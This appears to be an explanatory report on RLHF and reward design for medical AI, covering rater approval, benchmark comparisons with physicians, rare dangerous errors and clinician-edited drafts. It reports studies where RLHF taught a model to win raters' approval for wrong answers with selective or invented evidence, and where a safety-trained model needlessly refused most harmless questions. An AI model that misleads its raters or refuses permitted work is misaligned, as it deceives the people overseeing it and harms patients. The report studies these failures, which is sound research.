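If half of a model's answers are correct, and raters approve 80% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones, they approve 60% overall. Raising the share of correct answers to 60% would raise approval to 64%. Keeping the share at half but making the wrong answers more convincing, so that raters approve 65% of them, would raise it to 72.5%. The reward doesn't distinguish between these two changes, and on questions that are too hard for the model, only the second may be possible. Sycophancy learned from users is a related problem, but here the rater may have no prior opinion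 for the model to agree with.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) showed that RLHF can make people more likely to accept a model's wrong answers. The study used RLHF to train a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers. The questions had known answers, and the reward model was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. Thirty-five people hired online had three minutes to judge each answer. After the model was trained, their approval rose by 9.4 points while correctness barely changed. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. The model had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence.

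The effect also appeared in programming, where acceptance of wrong programs rose by 18.3 points. The researchers rewarded the model for passing two simple tests, which they used to imitate how people check code. After training, the model's programs passed such tests more often but were harder to read.

The models were small and are now old, and three minutes is too little time to read a passage of about 5,000 tokens. But clinicians rating a summary of a long patient record may also lack the time to read the whole record. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with clinicians as judges, so the size of the effect in medicine is unknown.

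A newer experiment shows that wrong answers that look well sourced can persuade physicians. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology physicians answer multiple-choice questions on their own. The physicians then saw an answer from CORA, an AI system that cites medical sources, judged whether the citations supported it, and could change their own answer. In 48 cases, the physician had been right and CORA was wrong. Physicians kept their answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they judged that no citation supported CORA's, but in only 8 of the 23 where they judged that at least one did.

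The numbers are small, and physicians who already found an answer plausible may have been more likely to see support for it. CORA also wasn't trained on their reactions. But if developers trained a model on approval from doctors like these, the model could earn more reward by attaching a plausible citation to a wrong answer.

### Can doctors still improve the best models' answers?

In 2025, as part of HealthBench, OpenAI tested whether physicians could improve on its models' answers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, answers from September 2024 models scored higher after physicians edited them, while physicians who wrote without AI scored lowest. By April 2025, unedited answers from GPT-4.1 and o3 outscored the physicians. DHInsights, a health technology publication, reports that the human responses were no longer significantly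 better than those of the 2025 models.

This result shows that editing stopped raising the rubric score, but editing may still have helped patients. In *Editing with AI* (2025), doctors who edited AI replies to patients mostly wanted them shorter, more conversational and more reassuring, though they also corrected some errors. Shorter replies tend to lose points on rubrics, and correcting a dose adds no points unless a criterion covers it. OpenAI itself cautions that doctors don't normally write chat-style answers.

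The company's next comparison, in April 2026, used HealthBench Professional. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians* reports that physicians wrote answers for tasks in their own specialty, with unlimited time and web access. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* gives the scores:

| Who or what answered | Score |
|---|---|
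| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Physicians | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.2 | 36.1 |

GPT-5.4 alone led the physicians by only 4.4 points. The Clinicians version, which can search medical literature, extended that lead by 10.9 points. OpenAI also built the test and ran its own models on it. But the choice of cases probably didn't favour the models, since about a third came from doctors trying to expose models' weaknesses, and OpenAI deliberately included more of the hardest conversations.

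A bigger problem is that the scores are a poor measure of dangerous mistakes. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) took answers written by o3, planted one clinical error in each and scored both versions. On HealthBench Professional, the rubrics were close to chance at distinguishing the original from the altered version. The questions had an average of only 2.16 criteria each, so most errors fell outside them. On the original HealthBench, the rubrics did somewhat better, but the most common result was still a tie. Clinical reviewers had judged that about 80% of a sample of these planted errors would change the diagnosis or treatment. Wrong doses were among the errors that reviewers considered most clearly dangerous and that rubrics detected least. A 15-point lead on such a test therefore can't show whether the model or the physicians would prescribe the wrong dose more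 often.

OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) gives evidence that doesn't depend on a rubric score. A separate panel of physicians reviewed 3,500 responses and rated GPT-5.5 Instant above physicians' own answers on every criterion, including accuracy. The panel also found that the model missed fewer warning signs. This is better evidence that the model writes good answers, but OpenAI published no scores and doesn't say whether the panel knew who had written each response. Shared blind spots or fluent writing could also have skewed the panel's ratings.

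The two 2026 comparisons show that a model can write a better answer than a physician working alone, but neither asked doctors to edit the model's answers, so a physician might still improve them. A doctor who couldn't write the best answer may still spot a wrong drug in it. In *Agentic systems for breast cancer treatment recommendations* (2026), oncologists found wrong recommendations, missing recommendations and invented references even in systems with high scores.

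A doctor's contribution can also make a good answer worse. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, gave models 61 difficult published cases, with and without a clinician's reasoning. When the clinician's list of possible diagnoses included the right one, models named it 20.4 percentage points more often on average, partly because they could copy it. When the clinician's list left it out, models named it 5.4 points less often. That drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o, while Gemini 3 Pro at its higher reasoning setting barely changed. The experiment changed prompts rather than parameters, so it doesn't measure the effect of training, but it suggests that developers should check whether an expert's correction is right before they reward a strong model for following it.

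### Helping raters catch more errors

The obvious first step is to give raters more time and better sources. A rater who can open the patient's record, look up the current guideline and answer "can't tell" is less likely to approve an error just because it sounds right. However, there is little evidence that this stops models from persuading people that wrong answers are right. Wen and colleagues also trained a model with rewards based on judgements from people who had no time limit. The share of its wrong answers that people accepted still rose from 41.0% to 65.1%, although the people who judged the final answers again had only three minutes.

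The dermatology experiment shows how much AI assistance can help. Chanda and colleagues report the first two figures below, and the other two can be calculated from their published counts across 736 decisions.

| Who answered | Correct |
|---|---|
| Physicians alone | 70.8% |
| Physicians after seeing CORA's answer | 82.6% |
| CORA alone | 87.5% |
| Perfect choice between the two | 94.0% |

CORA helped physicians correct 110 wrong answers, but they also changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Physicians with CORA did worse than CORA alone because they often rejected its correct advice. Their judgement was still valuable, since the last row shows 48 cases where they knew the answer and CORA got it wrong. The questions came from public tests that the model may have seen in training, so CORA could do worse on new cases.

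This experiment concerned answering questions, not rating a model's answers for training. No published trial seems to have tested whether AI critiques make clinicians better raters. A critique could point out a contradiction that a tired doctor would miss, but it could also lead the doctor to drop a correct objection. Having raters commit to a judgement first isn't enough to prevent this, since Chanda and colleagues' physicians did so and still gave up correct answers. Developers could at least keep the judgements from before and after the critique, and have a second doctor review the cases where they differ.

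AI critics also miss errors. In *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (2025), models were good at simple corrections, such as replacing a wrong diagnosis, but often overlooked subtle contradictions that physicians caught. One model failed to notice that a treatment plan didn't fit the patient's earlier circulation measurements. The models tested, including o1-mini and GPT-4.1, are now well behind the best models.

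Some claims can be checked without anyone's opinion. For example, a program can add up a Glasgow Coma Scale score if someone has extracted the right facts and chosen the right formula. Other claims can be compared with published evidence. Farrow and colleagues tested this on 380 pairs of answers, each made up of an original and a version with a planted error, that rubrics had scored equally. Their checker split each answer into claims and searched for evidence on each one. It identified the planted error and found it unsupported in about 78% of pairs. But it also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers, and nobody verified whether those were real errors. Automatically penalizing flagged answers might therefore penalize many sound ones, so for now such a checker seems better suited to selecting claims for doctors to review.

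Developers can also build evidence checks into the reward. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) reports that a model trained to stay faithful to its sources made unsupported claims 4.7% of the time, compared with 12–18% for standard models that search for evidence. These figures come from the project's own tests. Staying faithful to a source also doesn't help if the source is out of date.

Patient outcomes are the test least likely to mislead, but most studies don't measure them. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), physician reviewers found 12.7% fewer treatment errors when clinicians had used an AI advice tool. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the reduction was 21.5%. The physicians agreed only weakly on whether an error was present (kappa 0.26), so even the lower figure is uncertain.

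Outcomes such as deaths or emergency admissions depend less on anyone's opinion, but they arrive late and are often rare. If a serious harm affects 1% of patients and a better model would halve that, a trial needs about 4,700 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. A patient's outcome is also a poor label for a single answer, because many patients recover despite bad advice and some die even when the advice was good. Outcomes are therefore better for comparing finished models than for rewarding single answers during training.

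## How can training find and penalise rare, dangerous errors?

Developers have to search for rare errors on purpose and then give each one a cost that reflects the harm it could do, because ordinary preference pairs do neither. Suppose a hospital is choosing between two models, A and B, and can put a value on every answer. In 99.8% of cases A's answer is worth 1, but in the other 0.2% it causes grave harm, which counts as −1,000. B's answer is always worth 0.8. Doctors who compare the two will prefer A 99.8% of the time, yet the average value of an answer from A is

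$$0.998 \times 1 + 0.002 \times (-1{,}000) = -1.002.$$

A does more harm than good. It causes grave harm in 1 case in 500, and would be the better choice only if that rate were below about 1 in 5,000.

Collecting more pairs of the same kind won't correct this. The Bradley–Terry formula turns a 99.8% win rate into a score gap of about 6.2 in A's favour, whether the harm counts as −10 or −1,000,000. RLHF scores answers one at a time, so in principle a model could learn to answer like A in ordinary cases and like B in dangerous ones. But the reward model must first learn to recognise dangerous cases, and 1,000 randomly chosen pairs would contain only about two.

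### What a clean review proves

A doctor who reviews 100 of A's answers at random will probably find nothing wrong. If a model fails at rate $p$, the chance that $n$ random answers are all fine is $(1-p)^n$, which for A is 82%. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean review, statisticians set this chance to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

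because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. A hundred clean reviews leave open a rate of 3%, which is 15 times A's true rate. Ruling out a rate of 0.2% takes 1,500 clean reviews, and showing that a model like A is better than B would take 15,000. At five minutes each, roughly what ClinAlign's physicians spent per example, that is 1,250 hours of work.

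The bound also assumes that reviewers notice every failure. If they notice only half, it doubles to $6/n$.

Random review works when failures are common. Draelos and colleagues put 222 patient questions to four chatbots and found that 5% to 13% of the answers were unsafe, according to *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026). At those rates, 222 answers contain about 11 to 29 failures, which is enough to learn from. As models improve, failures become too rare to find by random review.

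### Looking where harm is likely

Reviewers can find more serious failures by focusing on conversations where an error would do the most harm. Suppose 5% of a chatbot's conversations mention a warning sign such as chest pain, and 90% of its serious failures occur in them. If the overall rate of serious failures is 0.2%, the rate in these conversations is 3.6%. A doctor who reviews 100 of them has a 97% chance of finding at least one serious failure, compared with 18% for 100 chosen at random from all conversations.

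The result needs reweighting before anyone quotes it as the chatbot's failure rate. If group $h$ makes up a share $W_h$ of all conversations and fails at rate $p_h$, the overall rate is $\sum_h W_h p_h$. If flagged conversations are 5% of the total and 4 in 100 of them fail, they add 0.05 × 4%, or 0.2 percentage points, to the overall rate. The doctor also needs to review some unflagged conversations, because a man who calls his heart attack "indigestion" may not trigger the flag.

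Clinicians can also write cases designed to make a model fail, which is called red-teaming. *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation* (Feier, Kocaman and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 690 scenarios drawn at random from 1,500 written by three clinicians. Some scenarios included deliberate complications, such as missing context or contradictory details. GPT-5 scored each answer from 0 to 1, and people checked about 10% of the scores, including those for every high-risk scenario.

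High averages hid some complete failures. Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 0.973 but scored 0 on at least one scenario, while GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, averaged 0.887 and never fell below 0.53. A single worst score is a noisy measure, so this doesn't show that the older model is safer. Developers can use the worst score to decide which answer to read first.

Most of the reviewers' corrections concerned suicidal thoughts, chest pain and drug interactions. GPT-5 had tended to overrate answers whose sympathetic wording hid a missing safety step. The draft reply to the man with chest pain, for example, opens with "I'm sorry you're feeling unwell" but never mentions an ambulance. If a judge with this bias also supplied the training reward, the model would learn to use sympathetic wording rather than include the necessary safety steps.

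The researchers all work for one health AI company, John Snow Labs, and GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the models being judged. More generally, a hospital can't use red-teaming to estimate how often a model will fail, because the cases are meant to be unusually hard. It still needs random sampling for that. But red-teaming can expose a failure before it affects a patient, and each failure found can become a training example.

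### NOHARM and the danger of leaving something out

The most detailed test of harm so far, from *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), suggests that models endanger patients mainly by omission. The test uses real questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists. The 2026 revision has 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties. Each case also has ten variants that change details that shouldn't affect the advice, for a total of 1,100 tasks.

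Eight language models first suggested everything a doctor might do in each case, sensible or not. After merging duplicates, the team had 4,249 possible actions. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated each action from 1 to 9 without seeing one another's ratings. A high rating means that omitting the action could harm the patient, and a low rating means that taking it could. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians gave the action the most extreme rating, a 1 or a 9.

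In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma had reacted severely to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed giving the dose more slowly after preventive medication, which is an error of commission.

Wu and colleagues tested 20 general models and four clinical tools that search medical sources. The share of cases with potential for severe harm ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%, and the clinical search tools had the lowest rates. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. An imaginary adviser who recommends nothing scored 37%, worse than every model they tested.

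These percentages describe potential harm in selected cases, not injuries to patients. An AI grader matched each answer to the physicians' ratings. It agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other (kappa 0.80 against 0.78), but it often marked an action as missing when the answer only implied it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a model may not have treated as part of the question. General models did better when Wu and colleagues explicitly asked for complete recommendations, so part of the problem is easy to fix. The clinical search tools did worse with the same request.

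A second benchmark, *IatroBench* (2026), supports the same conclusion. All six models it tested caused some harm by omission, and four of them scored below 0.5 for harm by commission. GPT-5.2 averaged 1.13 for omission and 0.09 for commission. Claude Opus marked the answers and was also tested, so its own low scores warrant some caution.

Raters judging an answer and doctors using the model can easily miss omissions. In a randomised study, Wu and colleagues had 101 generalist physicians write management plans for NOHARM cases. Those with access to GPT-5.4 wrote better plans than those with conventional resources, but they often left out appropriate actions that the model had suggested. Many AI systems working alone still scored higher than these physicians.

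NOHARM is better at showing what kinds of error a model makes than at measuring how often very rare errors occur. A model's results on the 11 versions of a case are strongly correlated, so the 1,100 tasks give about as much information as 120 to 180 independent ones. By the $3/n$ rule, even a model with a perfect result could still have a severe-harm rate as high as around 2%, ten times the rate at which model A causes grave harm.

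### Setting the cost of each error

Once a developer has found the errors, training needs to know how much each one matters. Suppose missing a serious illness costs $C_{\text{miss}}$ and a needless referral costs $C_{\text{over}}$. Referral is the better advice when the chance of illness $p$ satisfies

$$p > \frac{C_{\text{over}}}{C_{\text{miss}} + C_{\text{over}}}.$$

With the 99-to-1 ratio used earlier for heart attacks, the referral threshold is 1%. A model that maximises accuracy behaves as if both errors were equally harmful, and refers patients only when the probability is above 50%. *IyawoBench v2.0* (2026), a test of triage in Nigerian primary care, similarly criticises medical benchmarks that report a single accuracy figure, and scores models by expected cost instead.

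Sending everyone to hospital can be as bad as sending no one. Suppose the penalty is 99 for a missed heart attack and 1 for a needless trip, and that ten of 1,000 people with chest discomfort are having a heart attack. Sending nobody gives a total penalty of 10 × 99, or 990. Sending everybody causes 990 needless trips, for the same total. A model that catches nine of the ten heart attacks and sends 90 other people needlessly has a total of 99 + 90, or 189. A needless trip frightens the patient and takes up a doctor's time, and crowded emergency departments delay care for others.

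Current models both underrate and overrate urgency. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which ChatGPT Health rated emergencies as less urgent than they were in up to 52% of patients. In *AcuityBench* (2026), which tests how well models judge urgency, no model was best at avoiding both errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro underrated urgency least often but overrated it fairly often, while GPT-5-mini did the reverse.

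The contrast is starker in *GPAgentBench-2K* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which tested 16 models in a simulated general practice. The models questioned patients, ordered tests and then either treated each patient or referred them to a specialist. Claude Sonnet 4.6 needlessly referred only 13.4% of the patients whom a general practitioner could have treated, but it failed to refer 77.1% of those who needed a specialist. Kimi K2.6 needlessly referred 71.8% and missed 40.3%. Claude Opus 4.7 made the most accurate diagnoses of any model and still missed 67.2% of the necessary referrals, so accurate diagnosis doesn't ensure that a model will refer the patients who need a specialist.

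Even when developers penalise dangerous errors more heavily than others, the penalty can still be much too small. *LLM-Guided Evolution for Medical Decision Pipelines* (2026) selects triage programs by a score that weights overall accuracy at 85% and the share of emergencies caught at 15%. If one case in ten is an emergency, missing an emergency lowers this score only about 2.8 times as much as a false alarm. The project also sensibly rejects any program with accuracy below 50%, which stops a program from winning by calling every case an emergency.

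NOHARM's overall score weights mild, moderate and severe errors 1:8:24. Wu and colleagues chose these weights because they kept the ranking of models stable, not because anyone had judged a severe error to be 24 times as bad as a mild one. If a developer used them as training penalties, a model would be penalised less for one severe error than for 25 mild ones.

### Limiting the average harm

Mixing usefulness and harm into one score lets a model make up for danger by being helpful. In 2023, Dai and colleagues introduced a method called Safe RLHF that keeps them apart. As Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, raters compare answers once for helpfulness and once for harmfulness. The first set of comparisons trains a reward model $r$ and the second trains a cost model $c$. The language model then maximises reward subject to a limit $\tau$ on the expected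 cost:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] \le \tau.$$

In practice, training software replaces the limit with a price on harm, called the Lagrange multiplier and written $\lambda$. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) gives the resulting score as $r - \lambda c$. After each batch of answers, the software compares the average cost $\bar{c}$ with the limit and adjusts the price by a rule such as

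$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta(\bar{c} - \tau)\big),$$

where $\eta$ sets the speed of adjustment. The price rises while the model is too harmful and falls once it is within the limit. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adjusts the multiplier in this way for programs that treat simulated patients with sepsis or dangerously low blood pressure. Developers don't have to guess the right penalty in advance, but they do have to choose the limit.

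A limit on the average harm score still permits rare disasters. Suppose the limit is 0.1 per answer. One model gives slightly confusing advice, with a harm score of 1, in one answer out of 10. Another recommends a lethal dose, with a harm score of 1,000, in one answer out of 10,000. Both models pass because both average 0.1.

Rare errors also disrupt how heavily training penalises harm. If a model fails in 0.2% of its answers, a batch of 100 contains no failure 82% of the time. Training measures no harm in those batches, so it lowers the penalty even though the model is as dangerous as before. Like ordinary reward models, the cost model also learns only which answer is worse, not by how much.

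*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the changing penalty weight with a fixed one that applies only when the expected harm score exceeds the limit. This avoids some of the instability, but the guarantee still covers the average harm score, not each answer.

### Training on the worst answers

Another approach is to judge a model by its worst answers. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure also used in finance, is the average value of the worst share $\alpha$ of outcomes. The table applies it to models A and B. The middle column shows the result if a cost model underestimates the grave harm, scoring it −50 instead of −1,000.

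| Answers averaged | A, harm scored −1,000 | A, harm scored −50 | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Worst 10% | −19.0 | −0.02 | 0.8 |
| Worst 1% | −199.2 | −9.2 | 0.8 |

With the underestimate, A scores better on the overall average but clearly worse on its worst answers. This is CVaR's main appeal in medicine, where people can usually agree that an outcome is terrible but not on what number to assign it.

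*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes how Chaudhary and colleagues added conditional value at risk (CVaR) to RLHF in 2024. Their method tries to raise the average reward of the worst answers the model might give to each prompt. This helps when a model usually answers a question well but occasionally answers it terribly. It helps less when the question is rare and the model always gets it wrong, because that prompt has little effect on the average over all prompts. And if training samples only eight answers per prompt, as is common with GRPO, those samples will seldom include any of the worst 1%.

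Chittepu and colleagues' method, RAD, sorts the new model's answers and the starting model's answers from least to most harmful, then rewards the new model for being less harmful at each point. Developers can give extra weight to the most harmful end, and the team suggests that medical uses may need nearly zero tolerance there. In tests on general chat, models trained with RAD gave less harmful answers than those trained with Safe RLHF and were about as helpful.

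RAD's formula adds up the places where the new model improves and leaves out those where it gets worse. A model could therefore meet the target by making many ordinary answers slightly safer even if its most dangerous answers became more dangerous, unless the developer gave those most of the weight. A milder form of this problem had appeared in CRAFT's synthetic skin and chest images, where the average improved but the worst tenth hardly changed.

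Nobody seems to have tested CVaR or RAD on a medical model with clinicians' ratings of harm.

### Penalties in medical training

Four medical experiments have tried to train safer behaviour, and each shows how the result depends on what the reward leaves out.

In *Balancing Safety and Helpfulness in Healthcare AI Assistants through Iterative Preference Alignment*, Nghiem, Panda and colleagues (2025) trained four small models to refuse harmful medical requests and answer harmless ones. In each round, the model answered thousands of prompts, and a judge labelled each answer as accepting the request, responding with caution or refusing. The team then trained the model on these labels using DPO and a related method that only needs each answer to be rated good or bad. Most of the harmful prompts asked for unethical help, such as falsifying a patient's records, so the experiment provides little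 evidence about wrong doses or missed diagnoses.

After one round of training, the safety score of Meditron-8B rose from 0.57 to 0.81, but the share of harmless questions that it refused or answered too cautiously also rose, from 17% to 79%. Only about a quarter of the prompts were harmless, so a model that refused everything would have scored about 0.75 for safety. On these figures, training made the model worse on the team's own combined measure, which fell from about 0.67 to 0.57. That measure gives 60% of the weight to safety and 40% to avoiding needless refusals.

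The trade-off between safety and needless refusals isn't inevitable. Two general Llama models improved their safety scores by 8% and 13% in the same round, while the changes in their needless refusals ranged from a 44% fall to a 25% rise. Nghiem and colleagues rightly argue that the balance should depend on how a model is used. But in medicine a refusal can also cause harm, and a model that refused every NOHARM question would do no better than the adviser who recommends nothing.

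*MedAgent-R1*, the project that trained a model to stay faithful to its sources, also tested a reward that covered only the final answer. Accuracy on HealthBench rose by 9.5 points, while safety rose by 0.8 points, which could easily be chance. The share of claims that had no citation, or that the cited source didn't support, rose from 16.5% to 31.8%. The researchers give the example of a model that recommends the right heart drug but claims it cuts cardiac events by 38%, when the trial found 14%. A doctor who believes the larger figure might monitor the patient less closely.

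The project's remedy was a gate. The model earns credit for a correct answer only if every claim in its evidence summary passes a minimum level of support:

$$R = r_{\text{correct}} \times \mathbf{1}[\text{every claim supported}] + \text{smaller terms}.$$

With this reward, safety was 13.2 points higher than with the answer-only reward, and accuracy was no lower. A version that rewarded faithfulness but lacked the gate left 12.8% of claims unsupported, compared with 4.7% for the full method. In that version, the model was still rewarded for correct answers that rested on unsupported claims. The gate has no effect on omissions, though, so a reply to the man with chest pain could contain only supported claims and still not tell him to call an ambulance.

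In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, Murphy and Saenz (2026) trained MedGemma, a small medical model from Google, to question simulated patients before deciding what to do. The reward was the value of the final decision minus 0.03 for each question. In the main task, working out the cause of chest or abdominal pain, training raised the average value from 0.251 to 0.285, but on high-risk patients the value fell from 0.160 to 0.098. The model had learned to ask fewer questions, 1.8 on average instead of 2.5, when the ideal was about 3.9. With one high-risk patient, it usually asked one question and admitted the patient, whereas the ideal strategy was to ask four and start emergency treatment.

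Only 2 of the 60 test patients were high-risk, so the loss on those two lowered the overall average by just 0.002 and was easy to miss. Murphy and Saenz stress that two patients are far too few to measure the loss precisely.

They then gave the model extra credit during training for each question that reduced uncertainty about the patient's condition. The average value rose to 0.313, and the high-risk value returned to about its starting level. The clearest gain was among the 35 moderate-risk patients, where the share with at least one of 12 attempts close to the ideal rose from 38% to 67%.

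Pushing the model harder to ask questions made it ask too many. A version that learned to gather information separately from deciding did better on high-risk patients at its best point in training, but it asked 4.4 questions on average, and its share of near-ideal results on low-risk patients fell from 48% to 4%. By the end of training, it no longer did better on high-risk patients and still asked too many questions.

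A further test by Murphy and Saenz shows why the search for rare cases has to come first. When they removed all the high-risk examples from the supervised training data, the model did not choose emergency treatment in any sampled attempt, so reinforcement learning would have had no such choice to reward. When they kept 30% of those examples, the model sometimes chose emergency treatment, but two forms of reinforcement learning still failed to make it do so reliably.

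Chen and colleagues ran the most direct medical test of a safety limit. They added a Lagrange multiplier to GRPO to limit both missed and needless referrals. This worked better than ordinary GRPO, but they said the results were still far from clinically acceptable.

### Where the safety labels came from

A penalty is only as good as the judgement behind it, and clinicians supplied surprisingly little of that judgement in the training experiments.

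| Project | What decided whether an output was safe | What people contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues (a test only) | An AI grader applying physicians' ratings | 29 physicians rated possible actions for harm |
| Chen and colleagues | A program comparing the decision with the patient's record | Two senior physicians checked the cases |
| Nghiem and colleagues | For the Meditron result, the model itself in training and GPT-4o-mini in testing | The researchers labelled 200 answers to check GPT-4o-mini |
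| *MedAgent-R1* | A model that compares claims with sources in training, GPT-5.5 in testing | Three physicians listed the claims that good answers to 800 test questions should contain |
| Murphy and Saenz | Fixed rules in a simulator | The researchers chose the value of each outcome |

None of the four training projects used clinicians' severity ratings as the penalty, though that is the most obvious way to teach a model that a lethal dose is a worse error than a clumsy sentence. Only Chen and colleagues trained on doctors' decisions about real patients, and those labels record whether to refer, not how much harm a mistake would do. Murphy and Saenz acknowledge that no clinical experts validated their values.

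NOHARM's severity ratings are the right kind of data for training models to avoid dangerous errors, but there are too few of them. Wu and colleagues released 30 of their 100 cases and fine-tuned a small model to memorise the answers, to see how cheating would affect its scores. The model scored almost perfectly on those cases but not on the 70 private ones. Because the team intended the model to memorise, this result doesn't show that training on severity ratings would fail. Training models to avoid these errors would need many more cases, chosen to include the emergencies that random sampling misses.

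## Does checking outputs in the clinic catch errors and improve the model?

Clinicians who check AI drafts catch some dangerous errors but miss many others, and there is little public evidence that developers retrain models on the corrections. Safety training lacks expert labels, and a hospital whose doctors check thousands of drafts a month already has thousands of expert decisions on file. But most of those decisions are hard to interpret, and some would train a model to behave wrongly.

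### One reply, from draft to signature

Suppose a woman who takes warfarin writes to her clinic through its patient portal, a secure messaging site, to ask whether she can take ibuprofen for a headache. Software passes her message and a summary of her record to a language model, which drafts: "I'm sorry about your headache. Ibuprofen with food is fine for a few days. Please call us if it doesn't improve." The draft waits in a doctor's inbox. The doctor can send it unchanged, edit it or write a new reply, and nothing reaches the patient until the doctor sends it. Drafted clinic notes work similarly, except that the doctor signs the note and it enters the patient's record.

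If the doctor remembers the warfarin, they will replace the second sentence with a warning about bleeding. That protects this patient, but the correction can improve the model only if somebody gets permission to use it and trains on it.

Many clinics couldn't do that on their own. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that most live pilots ran inside the inbox of Epic, a supplier of electronic health records, and often used GPT-4 with some local customisation. A hospital with this arrangement can reword the model's instructions, but retraining GPT-4 generally depends on the supplier. The review also found that clinicians seldom used the drafts and edited nearly all of those they did use, and that time savings were inconsistent.

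### Why edits and silence make poor labels

An unused draft isn't necessarily a bad one. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* followed 75 health professionals at a large New York health system from October 2023 to August 2024. They used the drafts only 19.4% of the time, but the software drafted a reply to every message, and 80% of messages were never answered. A developer who counted every unused draft as a rejection would penalise many drafts that nobody had considered sending.

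A draft sent unchanged is just as ambiguous. The doctor may have checked it against the record or pressed "send" after reading the first line, and the hospital's logs could look the same in both cases.

Edits carry more information, but they mix safety corrections with style changes. In New York, physicians preferred shorter drafts, while support staff preferred more empathetic ones. Two people could therefore edit the same safe draft in opposite directions.

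A made-up example shows how badly these problems can distort training. Suppose a model writes 1,000 drafts, of which 60 contain a dangerous error. Doctors correct 20 of the errors and miss the other 40. They also reword half of the remaining 980 drafts for style. Only 20 of the 510 edited drafts contain a safety correction, and about 20 of the 490 unedited drafts are still dangerous. If the developer treats every sent reply as correct, the model learns to avoid 20 of the errors and repeat the other 40.

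Developers could reduce the damage by asking doctors to mark whether each edit was for safety or style, and by leaving unedited drafts out of training unless a second clinician has checked them independently.

### How much editing is a matter of taste?

In a study that appeared in July 2026, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, compared AI drafts with clinicians' own replies to the same messages. A judge model worked out how much of each draft the clinician could keep and how much they would need to delete or add. The score was

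$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

where $P$ is the share of the draft that matches the clinician's reply and $R$ is the share of the reply that the draft already covers. The best models averaged 0.25 to 0.26, which the team interprets as a 25–26% reduction in editing. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, covered 43% of what clinicians wrote, but only 20% of its own text matched theirs.

The researchers then used one clinician's reply as the draft for another, with three replies to each of 40 messages. The average score was 0.24. By this measure, clinicians would rewrite one another's replies about as much as they would rewrite the best models' drafts, so a heavily edited draft may contain no error. The measure probably overstates real editing, since a doctor who would have written something different may still accept a sound draft.

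The headline of Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) is stronger than this evidence supports. The team estimated edits with software and, as Patient Care Online (2026) notes, has yet to evaluate actual editing time or whether its best method reduces workload in practice.

Seegmiller and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train three small models on about 144,000 replies that clinicians had sent to patients. The share of the models' drafts that included a backup plan, such as whom to call if the patient felt dizzy, fell from 18% before this training to 2% after it. Of the clinicians' replies used for testing, 22% included a backup plan, but many of the test replies came from paid experts who had a list of themes to follow and no other patients waiting. The clinicians in the training data may have been too busy to add such advice, and the models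 copied the omission. When the team instead used DPO with pairs built around the themes, 25% of drafts included a backup plan. These percentages are approximate because another AI model classified the themes, but the fall from 18% to 2% is large.

### How many errors do reviewers catch?

Overall error rates can make reviewers look more reliable than they are, because most AI outputs they see are correct. A better test is how reviewers respond when the AI is wrong, and four experiments give some idea of this.

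In a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, summarised in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians answered 18 patient messages using AI drafts, some of which contained errors. In the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues, physicians answered questions before seeing an AI system's advice. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised crossover trial in which pathologists diagnosed lung samples with and without an AI model's prediction.

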